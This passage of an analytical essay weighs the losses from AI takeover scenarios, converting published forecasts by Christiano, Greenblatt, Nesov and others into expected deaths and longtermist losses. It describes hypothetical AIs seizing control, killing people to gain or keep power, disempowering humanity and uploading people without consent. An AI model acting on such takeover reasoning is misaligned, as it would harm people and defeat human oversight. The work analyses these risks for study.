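The outcomes discussed so far are, at worst, a wasted future. MacAskill and Assadi also describe an "infernotopia", in which the resources of the whole Solar System support a vast population living long lives of excruciating suffering. They ask whether someone facing this future should build a machine that would either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering began or make the hell ten times as large. They tentatively hold that a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, so the machine is worth building only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. They think the value of happiness may level off with scale, but that enlarging a hell always seems to make it worse.

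An outcome worse than extinction has a w above 1. If a bad future is half as bad as a good future is good, getting the bad one instead of the good one loses 1.5 times as much as extinction with nothing afterwards. The effect on the average w depends on both the probability and the severity of such outcomes. Suppose survival without control is otherwise as bad as extinction, but has a 1% chance of turning into a hell. If the hell is as bad as a good future is good, w rises only from 1 to 1.01. For w to reach 2, the hell would have to be 100 times as bad as that.

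Some ethical views imply that extinction would not be a loss. Suppose goodness has an upper limit that one common-sense utopia nearly reaches, while badness has no limit. An AI that filled all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering could then do more than 10²² times as much harm as the utopia does good. Forethought notes that even a minuscule chance of this outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt that goodness has such a limit, not to welcome extinction.

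An AI could cause suffering on a large scale without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it is an effective way to guide behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. A sceptic can answer that beings whose lives are worse than death would end them, so vast numbers of such lives are unlikely unless someone creates them on purpose, for instance to threaten people who care about suffering. But workers that an AI designs for its own ends may be unable to end their lives.

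However, the AI might build those workers whether or not it spared humanity. In that case, AI-caused extinction would lead to the same suffering as survival, both outcomes would lose more than the whole value of a good future, and the ratio of their losses would stay near 1. Both would also be worse than a pandemic that killed everyone before anyone built such an AI. The same goes for an AI that expands through space and takes resources that an alien civilisation would otherwise have used well, because human extinction in a nuclear war would have left those resources to the aliens. Survival is worse than AI-caused extinction only when the suffering depends on the survivors, as it would if the AI kept people alive in misery or hurt them to extract something from others.

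### Regaining control

The possibility of recovery lowers the weight. If people who lose control have a probability r of regaining it, and recovery restores everything they would otherwise have lost, the expected loss is (1 − r) × w. With w at 0.95 and r at 0.2, this is 0.76, and the earlier forecast falls from 0.385 to 0.10 + 0.76 × 0.30 = 0.328. Moving a fifth of the 30% into the good future also gives 0.328, so a forecaster should make only one of the two adjustments to avoid counting recovery twice.

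If people regain only a share m of what they lost, the loss shrinks by a fraction r × m. A 20% chance of regaining half the lost value, for example, reduces w from 0.95 to 0.855. Recovery may be only partial because the AIs may settle distant galaxies while humans are still trying to regain control of Earth. MacAskill and Assadi think an advanced civilisation could probably defend a star system even against a much richer attacker, given the distances. If so, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely.

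They also expect AI to make political arrangements far more durable. An AI can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals haven't drifted. It might enforce a constitution for as long as it had power to run. Temporary control can become this durable in stages. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and might acquire advanced AI during those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi judge that some such lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

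Sceptics about persistence think that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, including those of dictatorships and world wars. If they are right, r is close to 1 and very little is lost in longtermist terms when humans survive without control. According to the paper, this argument for ignoring lost control is equally an argument for ignoring AI-caused extinction, because all that would matter is whether some civilisation descended from humans survives, and a civilisation of AIs would qualify even if it had killed every human. A more modest doubt is that an AI with fixed goals would still keep learning, and new evidence might change how it understood the concepts in which those goals were written. Over a very long time, that could loosen its rule. It wouldn't necessarily return power to humans, though, and r includes only cases in which they regain it.

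A small chance of escape can add up if people get to try repeatedly. At 1% per century, the chance of escaping at least once in a hundred centuries is about 63%. But the survivors also have to last that long. If they also face a 1% chance of extinction each century, their chance of ever escaping is only about 50%.

### Whether the future was ever that long

Free humans face the same accumulation of risk, and the philosopher David Thorstad has built a challenge to longtermism on it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad observes that people who think existential catastrophe likely this century often also think the future astronomically valuable, and argues that the first belief undermines the second. If the risk of extinction is q in every century, the expected number of future centuries is

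(1 − q) ÷ q

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 20% per century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. At 0.1%, it would survive 999. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six. If later centuries were equally dangerous, humanity would almost certainly not last the billion years in Kent's and Parfit's arguments. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk to about two in a million per century.

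Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to published estimates of how many people are yet to live. One of MacAskill's estimates assumes ten billion people on Earth for 500 million years, and it falls from 5 × 10¹⁶ lives to 4 × 10¹⁰ at a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad adds that the population may not stay at ten billion. Fertility is already below replacement in most developed countries, and he cites a projection by the demographers Geruso and Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

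If the future is shorter, people alive today make up a larger share of the lives lost to extinction. With 40 billion expected future lives and eight billion present ones, extinction destroys 48 billion lives, and present people account for a sixth of them. If a takeover spares everyone now alive but destroys the whole future, w is 40 ÷ 48, or 0.83. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions, with ten billion people per century in every row but the last.

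| Assumption about the future | Expected future lives | Present people's share of the loss from extinction | w if nobody alive dies but the future is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years with no extinction | 10¹⁷ | 0.000008% | 0.99999992 |
| 0.1% risk per century | 10¹³ | 0.08% | 0.9992 |
| 1% risk per century | 10¹² | 0.8% | 0.992 |
| 20% risk per century | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 17% | 0.83 |
| Birth rates keep falling, no catastrophe | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 21% | 0.79 |

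These figures slightly exaggerate the present generation's share because they count each present person as a whole life, although most have already lived a good part of theirs. Even so, deaths during the takeover now noticeably affect w. If 35% of people die, w in the 20% row rises from 0.83 to 0.89, whereas with 10¹⁷ future lives it would hardly change. The absolute stakes change far more than w does. Going from the top row to the 20% row cuts the number of future lives by a factor of 2.5 million but lowers w by less than a fifth.

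Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. He leaves out catastrophes that people survive, partly because on many views little value would remain after one. Extending the numbers to w therefore goes beyond what he argues.

Longtermists mostly answer that the risk won't stay high. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad agrees that this would restore most of the value, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the expected future is about 640 centuries, and w returns to 0.999. But he thinks the usual arguments for the hypothesis are weak. The argument that humanity will grow wiser lacks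 detail. In one economic model, richer societies buy more safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the feared risk comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but hardly from a misaligned superintelligence, which a few Martian colonists would be unlikely to stop.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects to assuming a constant annual risk of extinction. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand years. The reply argues that this is implausibly low. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur every year, but building superintelligence may be a transition that humanity has to survive only once. Uncertainty about the rate also lengthens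 the expected future. If annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected survival times are roughly 1,000 and 10,000 years, which average 5,500. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 1,800 years. The reply estimates a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, a figure it acknowledges is subjective.

Even much smaller chances are enough to keep w high. A 5% chance of the full billion years gives 5 × 10¹⁵ expected lives, which puts w above 0.99999. At one in 100,000, w is still about 0.99. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that Thorstad's corrections remove only a few orders of magnitude from a number that could lose dozens and still be large. A poster in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* also suspects that Thorstad has looked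 harder for errors that inflate the future than for errors that shrink it. Thorstad replies to such arguments that a claim with little evidence doesn't earn a respectable probability just because denying it would be bold. That is a fair objection to the 5% figure, but w reaches 0.83 even with no chance of lasting safety, so a much lower weight for a future wholly lost would need a different argument.

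*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. Suppose free humans would face a 20% risk in every century, while an AI in control would prevent wars and engineered plagues and keep ten billion people living well on Earth for a million years. The future under AI control would contain 10¹⁴ lives, compared with an expected 4 × 10¹⁰ if humans had stayed in charge. By a simple count of lives, losing control would be an enormous gain, and w would be far below zero. A longtermist can resist this conclusion by holding that life without self-government is worth very little, or by expecting that free humans would also learn to use AI to make themselves safe. The second answer relies on the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad disputes.

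## What people alive today lose if they survive without control

If only people now alive count, a takeover that kills no one seems to have a loss weight w close to 0, so nearly all the expected loss in a forecast would come from deaths. Whether w is really that low depends on how much people can lose without dying, and on what their lives would have been like if they had kept control.

### Why count only people who exist

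Suppose someone lets a child drown, then has another baby to make up for it. Nearly everyone would be appalled, even if the second child were as happy as the first would have been. If only total happiness matters, it's hard to explain what was wrong. The person-affecting view offers a simple explanation: the first child lost a life, while a baby who never exists loses nothing.

The view also avoids what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If more total welfare is always better, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that lives very well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reasoning could also oblige people to make grave sacrifices to create the extra lives.

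The best-known difficulty for the view is the non-identity problem, which Parfit illustrated with the example of a wasteful generation. The waste didn't make that generation's distant descendants worse off, provided their lives are worth living, because without it other people would have been born. Parfit asked how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

A gradual loss of control could fit this pattern exactly. Imagine that governments hand power to AIs that treat everyone now alive very well, and that 150 years later the AIs begin to squeeze people's descendants into poverty. Those descendants owe their existence to the handover. On the person-affecting view it harmed nobody, so w is 0, which most people would find hard to accept. (Most defenders of the view do object to creating lives so miserable that they are worse than nothing, so a future of torment would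 still count.)

Philosophers have proposed several responses, which affect w differently. Some accept the implication. Others think an act can harm people without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. They could count the impoverished descendants as victims and still ignore the people who would have filled distant galaxies, since those people never exist. Pluralists give some weight to existing people's interests and some to the overall value of the future, and even with a very small weight, the future can count for more than existing people's interests. If each of Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives counts for a millionth as much as a present one, together they count as much as 100 billion present lives. A takeover that killed nobody but destroyed that future would then have a w of about 0.93.

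### Losses that a death count leaves out

A strict count of the living can still include much more than death.

| What a survivor might lose | In a count of deaths? | In a count of life-years? |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, such as comfort, health or company | No | Only where the loss shortens life |
| Security against later harm | Only if the count includes later deaths | Yes, if it includes the risk of later deaths |
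| Political freedom | No | No |
| Hopes for children and grandchildren | Only the deaths of children already alive | Only the years those children lose |
| Longer life from well-behaved AI | No | Only if the baseline includes those years |

Health economists handle the first row with quality-adjusted life-years, multiplying each year by a number for how good it is. If life under AI rule were 80% as good as life today, 40 years of it would count as 32. Each survivor's loss would then be 0.2 of the loss from dying, the fraction called s earlier.

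Insecurity can matter even if the AI treats people well at first. Suppose an average survivor would otherwise live another 40 years, which corresponds to a steady 2.5% chance of dying each year. Adding a 1% annual chance that the AI kills everyone cuts remaining life expectancy to about 29 years and makes s 0.29, even though nobody died in the takeover. One suggestion in the discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is that a stingy superintelligence might also let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. A longtermist might see some value in that, but for people alive today it would be as bad as extinction.

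Political freedom is harder to measure because people can lose it without noticing any difference in their daily lives. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not it ever does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. On Pettit's definition, people would therefore lose their freedom as soon as the AI took control, even if it treated them well afterwards.

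There is some evidence that ordinary people value this kind of freedom highly. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary societies. These varied at random in six ways, including the respondent's own income, public health insurance and whether there were free elections. Free elections raised the chance that someone would choose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and by more than 50 in the United States, a larger effect than any other feature had. From these choices, Adserà and colleagues estimate that people's incomes would have to roughly triple before they would give up free elections.

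The tripling is an extrapolation, since personal incomes in the experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average. Respondents' answers also had no consequences for them, and they were probably picturing a human dictatorship, which many people would fear more than a benign AI. They didn't have to weigh elections against staying alive, so the results don't give a value for s. But the results do suggest that s is above 0 for many people, even if they would live in comfort.

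Hopes for children make it harder to decide whose interests to count. Children alive today count in their own right, and they have more years at stake than their parents. Grandchildren who don't yet exist don't count in their own right, but their grandparents' wish for them to live well might. Bostrom treats the welfare of loved ones as part of a person's own interests when he asks how soon people should want superintelligence. He thinks concern for the young and concern for the old roughly cancel out in that case. They don't cancel here, because a child's bad life under AI rule is a loss to both the child and the parents. But a child's death is also a loss to both, so including concern for family may not change w very much.

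Even if an AI takeover killed no one, survivors might be traumatised by knowing that humanity's future has closed. Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. Using contractualism, which judges an act by whether the individuals it affects could reasonably object to it, Finneron-Burns concludes that only the last two reasons count.

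### Would daily life change?

The size of these losses depends on what life without control is like. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people who lose their influence could eventually lose the means to live, even if no AI seizes power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because they need people to function. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers. States depend on people to pay taxes, fight in wars and obey the law without constant coercion.

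If AI can do all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that don't. As people lose their wages, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens think. Citizens might try to protect their economic position through politics, but by then the companies replacing them would have more money to spend on political influence.

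Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes of losing control. In "relative disempowerment", people remain wealthy through investments or state payments but control a shrinking share of a booming economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, though entertainment could be almost free. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive because other business is more profitable.

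David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that life would probably improve for most people at first, perhaps for a long time. He is frightened of the later period, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or power is scarce again. A family living on an acre might then seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of simulated minds. Duvenaud thinks people could lose political freedom sooner. If 30% or 40% of them had no work and spent their days agitating for larger payments, a government might restrict protest to survive, and it would no longer need people to move about freely and go to work.

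A present-generation count depends heavily on when the scarcity arrives. Most people now alive will suffer from it if it arrives in 30 years, but if it arrives in 150, with ordinary lifespans, it will affect only their descendants, whom the count leaves out.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge took a more relaxed view of the same future. Millidge agrees that losing control would be very bad for "humanity", but points out that almost no individual has any control now. Someone with an ordinary job could be replaced by another worker tomorrow. Their vote almost never decides an election, they had no say in whether smartphones were invented, and they will grow old and die whether they want to or not. Most such people are still reasonably happy, and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies. It may matter little to them whether the scientists they never meet are humans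 or AIs. If they also receive a modest share of a much richer economy, they could live far better than they do today.

Both sides use the English aristocracy as an example. As Duvenaud understands it, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but missed out on most of the wealth from the Industrial Revolution and ended up slightly poorer. Millidge looks at their descendants, who have lost their power but are still richer than average and no longer die of smallpox. But those descendants benefited from an economy that still employed humans and sold them medicine, and an AI economy might do neither.

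Millidge is right about individuals, but that doesn't refute the argument about people collectively. One worker has no power over an employer who can easily hire another, but employers still need workers, which gives all workers a little protection. AI could remove that protection from people who never knew they had it. Respondents in the democracy experiment also valued elections highly, even though each would have only one vote among millions.

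But people can live well without being useful to the economy. Retirees live on pensions and savings, and some rich countries spend around 30% of GDP on welfare. Those arrangements exist in societies where humans vote and expect to grow old themselves, so they're weak evidence of how AIs would treat humans. Millidge suggests that AIs might respect human property because it would be too small a part of their economy to be worth taking. Millidge also accepts that one dominant AI would have no incentive to share, and that fierce competition among many AIs could leave nothing for humans. Duvenaud finds it plausible that humans would keep "some small rent forever".

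Both accounts also assume continued progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios combine uninterrupted AI progress with the steady disempowerment of humans. A political backlash or an economic crisis could interrupt either. In a present-generation count, relative disempowerment makes s small, while absolute disempowerment could bring it close to 1. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

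### What the survivor would otherwise have had

People who agree about what daily life would be like under AI rule could still disagree about w, because they measure the loss from different baselines. If a survivor lives another 40 comfortable years, and would have lived just as long and as well without AI, then the survivor has lost nothing compared with life today, and w is 0.

Now suppose that AI would otherwise have gone well and cured ageing. Bostrom's life-expectancy model gives people 1,400 more years in that case. The same survivor has missed 1,360 of them, and w is 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.97. In general, if B is the number of years in the baseline and L is the number a survivor gets, and all years are equally good,

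w = (B − L) ÷ B

| Years a survivor lives | w against life today (40 years) | w against a good AI future (1,400 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 100 | −1.5 | 0.93 |
| 1,400 | −34 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the first column shows how w can become negative. An AI that takes control and also shares its medicine may leave people better off than they are now. Bostrom says the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, since many people might survive it. That figure holds only if the survivors gain a great deal, because if they merely lived out their normal lifespans, a takeover that killed anyone would shorten the average life.

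The second column counts only people alive today, yet its result is close to the longtermist one. A person-affecting view can therefore treat comfortable survival without control as a disaster. Because the 1,360 missing years are a loss to people who already exist, the estimate avoids both the non-identity problem and the objection that nobody owns the distant galaxies.

The size of the loss depends on how much people value very distant years. If they discount the future at 3% a year and face a constant risk of death that gives them an average of either 40 or 1,400 more years, those lives are worth about 18 and 33 years today. Discounting therefore lowers w from 0.97 to 0.44. Someone who thinks that life beyond about seventy adds almost nothing would put w near 0. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, arguing that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings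 illness and loneliness, which advanced medicine could prevent.

The choice of baseline can completely change which outcome seems to matter. Take the earlier forecast of 10% for extinction, 30% for survival without control and 60% for a good future, and assume that survivors live 40 years. Against a good AI future, the expected loss per person is

0.10 × 1,400 + 0.30 × 1,360 = 548 years

Survival without control accounts for 408 of those years, almost three quarters, and deaths from extinction account for the rest. Compared with life today, the expected loss is 4 years, all from deaths in extinction, and survival without control involves no loss. The good future brings an expected gain of 816 years.

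However, the choice of baseline doesn't change the forecast. The average person can expect 852 more years, which is 548 fewer than 1,400 and 812 more than 40. Two people who use different baselines will therefore rank policies in the same order by expected years of life, if both include the gains. Someone who takes a w of 0 from the first baseline but ignores how much better good outcomes are than life today would wrongly see no benefit in turning a comfortable takeover into a good future, even though it would give each person 1,360 more years.

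### When deaths dominate

If a fraction f of people die in outcomes short of extinction, and each survivor loses s, deaths make up most of the loss from those outcomes when

f > (1 − f) × s

If f is 35%, the guess in Redwood Research's notes, survivors would have to lose, on average, more than 54% as much as each person who dies for their losses to outweigh the deaths. With a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of such a takeover, deaths contribute 20.5 percentage points to the expected loss, and survivors' losses can contribute at most 19.5 unless their lives are worse than death. Deaths therefore make up 52% of the total even against the 1,400-year baseline.

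If nobody dies in the takeover, w equals s, so survivors' losses outweigh the deaths from extinction once s exceeds the one-third threshold found earlier. If life under AI rule is as long and comfortable as today's, s is probably below one third, unless people value self-government very highly. Poverty or constant danger could raise s above one third, and so could measuring the loss against a future with much longer lives.

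When extinction is less likely, a smaller loss to each survivor is enough to outweigh the expected deaths. For someone who expects a 1% chance of extinction and a 39% chance of a bloodless takeover, the break-even value of s is about 0.026. Losing political freedom would then outweigh the expected deaths if it were as bad for each survivor as losing 3% of their remaining life.

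## Published forecasts converted into expected losses

The earlier examples used a made-up forecast of 10% for extinction and 30% for survival without control. Converting a real forecast requires a separate probability for each outcome, or at least one for deaths. Few people have published probabilities for both outcomes, and those who have mostly did so in forum posts and comments. The calculations below set the loss weight w at 0.95 for the longtermist loss. For the present-generation loss, they include only deaths, so anything survivors lose would be additional.

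### Christiano's 46%

Paul Christiano published one of the more detailed breakdowns in April 2023, after quoting a few numbers on a podcast and seeing people misinterpret them. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% is a sum:

- 22% is for an AI takeover. AI that people build accounts for 15 points of this, and still smarter AI that those systems build accounts for the other 7.
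- 9% is for mass death without a takeover, for example in a war or terrorist attack that new technology makes more destructive.
- 15% is for other failures, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most people die within the same ten years. Takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of that, and the remaining 9 are the same 9 that appear in the list.

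For a longtermist, all 46 points count. Christiano didn't say how often "most people die" would mean that everyone dies, but at w = 0.95 the answer barely matters. If all 20 points are extinction, the expected loss is

0.20 + 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.447

and if none of them are, it is 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.437.

Counted in deaths, the total loss is 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.20. This assumes that the expected share of people who die is about equal to the probability that more than half of humanity dies. The two could differ, because a 20% chance of that outcome is compatible with expected deaths of only 10% of people, or of well over 20%. When a reader asked, Christiano said the share of people he expected to die was also fairly close to 20%. With eight billion people alive, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths.

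| Part of the forecast | Points of the 46% | Points of the 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 22 (48% of the total) | 11 (55%) |
| Mass death without takeover | 9 (20%) | 9 (45%) |
| Other failures | 15 (33%) | 0 |

The 15 points for other failures fall to zero in the second column. They make up a third of a longtermist's expected loss, but someone who counts only deaths has no reason to work on them. The points for takeover fall by half, since most people survive in about half of those cases. Mass death without a takeover still counts for 9 points, so its share of the loss rises from 20% to 45%. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore worry nearly as much about war and terrorism in an age of powerful AI as about AI takeover, while a longtermist should worry more than twice as much about takeover as about those other causes of mass death.

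Counting survivors' losses would raise the present-generation loss above 0.20. If the expected deaths all fall within the 46%, people survive in the other 26 percentage points, and the total loss is 0.20 + 0.26 × s, where s is each survivor's loss as a fraction of the loss from dying. At s = 0.2, the total is about 0.25. The survivors' losses exceed the loss from deaths only if s is above 0.77.

Another problem with the 9% is that Christiano described it in two ways. In one place he called it the chance that "most humans die" for reasons other than takeover, but in the sum that produces 46% he called it an "additional extinction probability". He later said that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two were about equal. The difference matters less for counting deaths than for longtermist estimates because, as Parfit argued, survivors of a war that kills most people may be able to rebuild.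 If humanity fully recovered from two thirds of these disasters, the 46% would fall by 6 points to 40%.

Other writers have quoted the 46% without the breakdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes it in a list introduced as estimates of extinction risk, but also warns that definitions of "doom" vary. A 46% chance of extinction would mean 3.7 billion expected deaths, more than twice what Christiano forecast.

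His views have since become more urgent. In September 2026, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He lectured in Toronto two months later, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of AI takeover within three years and thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition or shortly after it. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives one-in-three odds of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the chance of a disastrous outcome is 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

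None of these figures can replace the ones from 2023. An AI that could overthrow a government might not do it, and "disastrously" doesn't distinguish death from loss of control. Getting a figure for mass death from the 50%, about 25%, would require assuming that all of it is takeover and applying a three-year-old ratio, in which half of takeovers kill most people, to a new probability. The 50% also depends on companies going at full speed. Christiano's 22% in 2023 allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, and he already put the chance at about 50% without them.

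### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths in September 2025. They assume that a takeover has happened and ask who dies. His guesses of a 25% chance of extinction, and of 35% of people dying in the other cases, give expected deaths of 51%. Christiano's figures imply almost the same, since 11 ÷ 22 is 50%. (One reader pointed out that Christiano's 11 points cover only the first ten years. If he gave another 3 points to takeovers that kill most people after that, the ratio would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%.)

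Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to AIs' industrial expansion. AIs that build factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, killing people as a by-product. He gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. AIs might also kill people to seize power or keep it. This adds about 5 percentage points to the extinction risk, and Greenblatt expects it to kill about a quarter of people if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have more reason to kill, because human resistance would be a greater threat to it. The remaining 4 percentage points or so come from AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training.

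Greenblatt's estimate for deaths during the takeover relies on a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small part of the population. In the comments on the notes, a reader objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that an AI might still prefer to build up power gradually, because mass killing would provoke a stronger response. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on how strong the AI is when it tries to take over.

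### Would a slight concern for humans be enough?

The case for survival rests on how little an AI would give up to keep humans alive. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the loss would be well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might bring the loss closer to a trillionth.

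An AI might make such a sacrifice because it cares slightly about people, or because someone else does. For example, it might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. It might also engage in "acausal trade", a proposed kind of bargain between parties that can't communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts the other will do the same. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a very small motive of some kind, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. It could fall short if an impatient AI refused to wait even a month, if rival AIs were unable to slow down together, or if an AI never got to such a low-priority task. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

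The strongest criticism in the discussion is that an AI with a slight preference for saving humans can still devote no resources to it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, if saving the Earth means giving up a galaxy that the AI could use for something it likes better, the AI will take the galaxy, however small a fraction of its total that galaxy is. Another reader estimated that the matter needed to support one person for one second could instead do as much computation as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. An AI that cares about computation may therefore have to give up a great deal of it to keep people alive.

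Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, one that would lead the AI to set aside a small share of whatever it has. People often seem to have this kind of concern, and he argued that even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this is a quirk of human psychology, and that training an AI to pursue goals gives no particular reason to expect the AI to share it. One critic added that an AI with many small motives might have other plans for the Earth, such as restoring its ecosystems or making it beautiful, and that some of these would be easier to carry out without humans.

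The disagreement is hard to resolve because there is no direct evidence about the motives of AIs that could take over the world. The 70% figure clearly depends on the AIs having the kind of concern Greenblatt describes, or on their having a trading partner who does. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic during the discussion, putting the chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons at about 35% and relying more on trade. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to 35%.

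People also disagree about what counts as dying. Redwood Research's notes count uploading someone without consent as a death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. One reader expected AIs to prefer uploads because stored minds are cheaper to keep and easier to trade than living people in shelters. If so, a present-generation estimate would depend mostly on whether the copy is still the same person and whether anyone ever runs it. Greenblatt agreed that a copy that stays paused forever is effectively dead.

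### Does the death toll matter?

Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about this shouldn't change people's actions much "on typical worldviews". He suggests that it makes little difference whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely. Many people would choose the higher number. The best-known example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

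If 90% represents that view, Greenblatt's claim can be tested by changing the probability of extinction and keeping everything else the same. For extinction at 25%, the two losses from a takeover are

longtermist: 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.96

deaths: 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.51

and the other rows follow in the same way.

| Chance of extinction, given takeover | Longtermist loss | Expected share of people who die |
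|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.955 | 0.42 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 0.94 |

Going from 25% to 90% raises the longtermist loss by about 3% and expected deaths by more than 80%, from 4.1 billion to 7.5 billion. The claim is therefore correct for a longtermist with a w of 0.95, but it depends on that weight. At w = 0.5, the longtermist loss would rise by about half, from 0.625 to 0.95.

Even for someone who counts only deaths, the disagreement over how many people a takeover would kill might not matter much. A takeover that kills four billion people is still worth enormous effort to prevent. The death toll given takeover less than doubles from Greenblatt's view to the 90% view, while estimates of the chance of takeover vary far more. Christiano's estimate of that chance more than doubles depending on whether people try to prevent a takeover.

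The disagreement matters more to someone who must choose between preventing takeovers and making them less deadly. Suppose extinction is 90% likely after a takeover, and a project could cut this to 25% without changing the chance of takeover. A longtermist should value the project as much as preventing about 3% of takeovers, while someone counting deaths should value it as much as preventing 45% of them.

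### Nesov and Levin

Vladimir Nesov, who expects AIs to leave humanity comfortable but confined, gives about a 20% chance of extinction and perhaps a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe. Nearly all of the remaining 78% is permanent disempowerment. (Nesov allows about 1% for futures that go against what people would want even within their limited resources.) The longtermist loss is

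0.20 + 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.94

or 0.98 if value is proportional to resources, which makes w almost exactly 1. If nobody dies in the disempowered futures, expected deaths are 20%.

Nesov's and Christiano's forecasts therefore imply the same expected death toll, and a government that counted only its living citizens' lives would treat them as equally alarming. But the longtermist loss from Nesov's forecast is twice that from Christiano's, and close to the loss from a 90% chance of extinction. Nesov also thinks the way to preserve humanity with the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and either run them as uploads or rebuild their bodies later. Anyone who counts being digitised as death would have to raise the expected toll from 20%, possibly to as much as 98%.

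The researcher John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt's notes with a forecast that sorts outcomes by the number of deaths:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny remnant of humanity living as if in a zoo
- 8% for a disaster that kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for fewer than 1% of people dying

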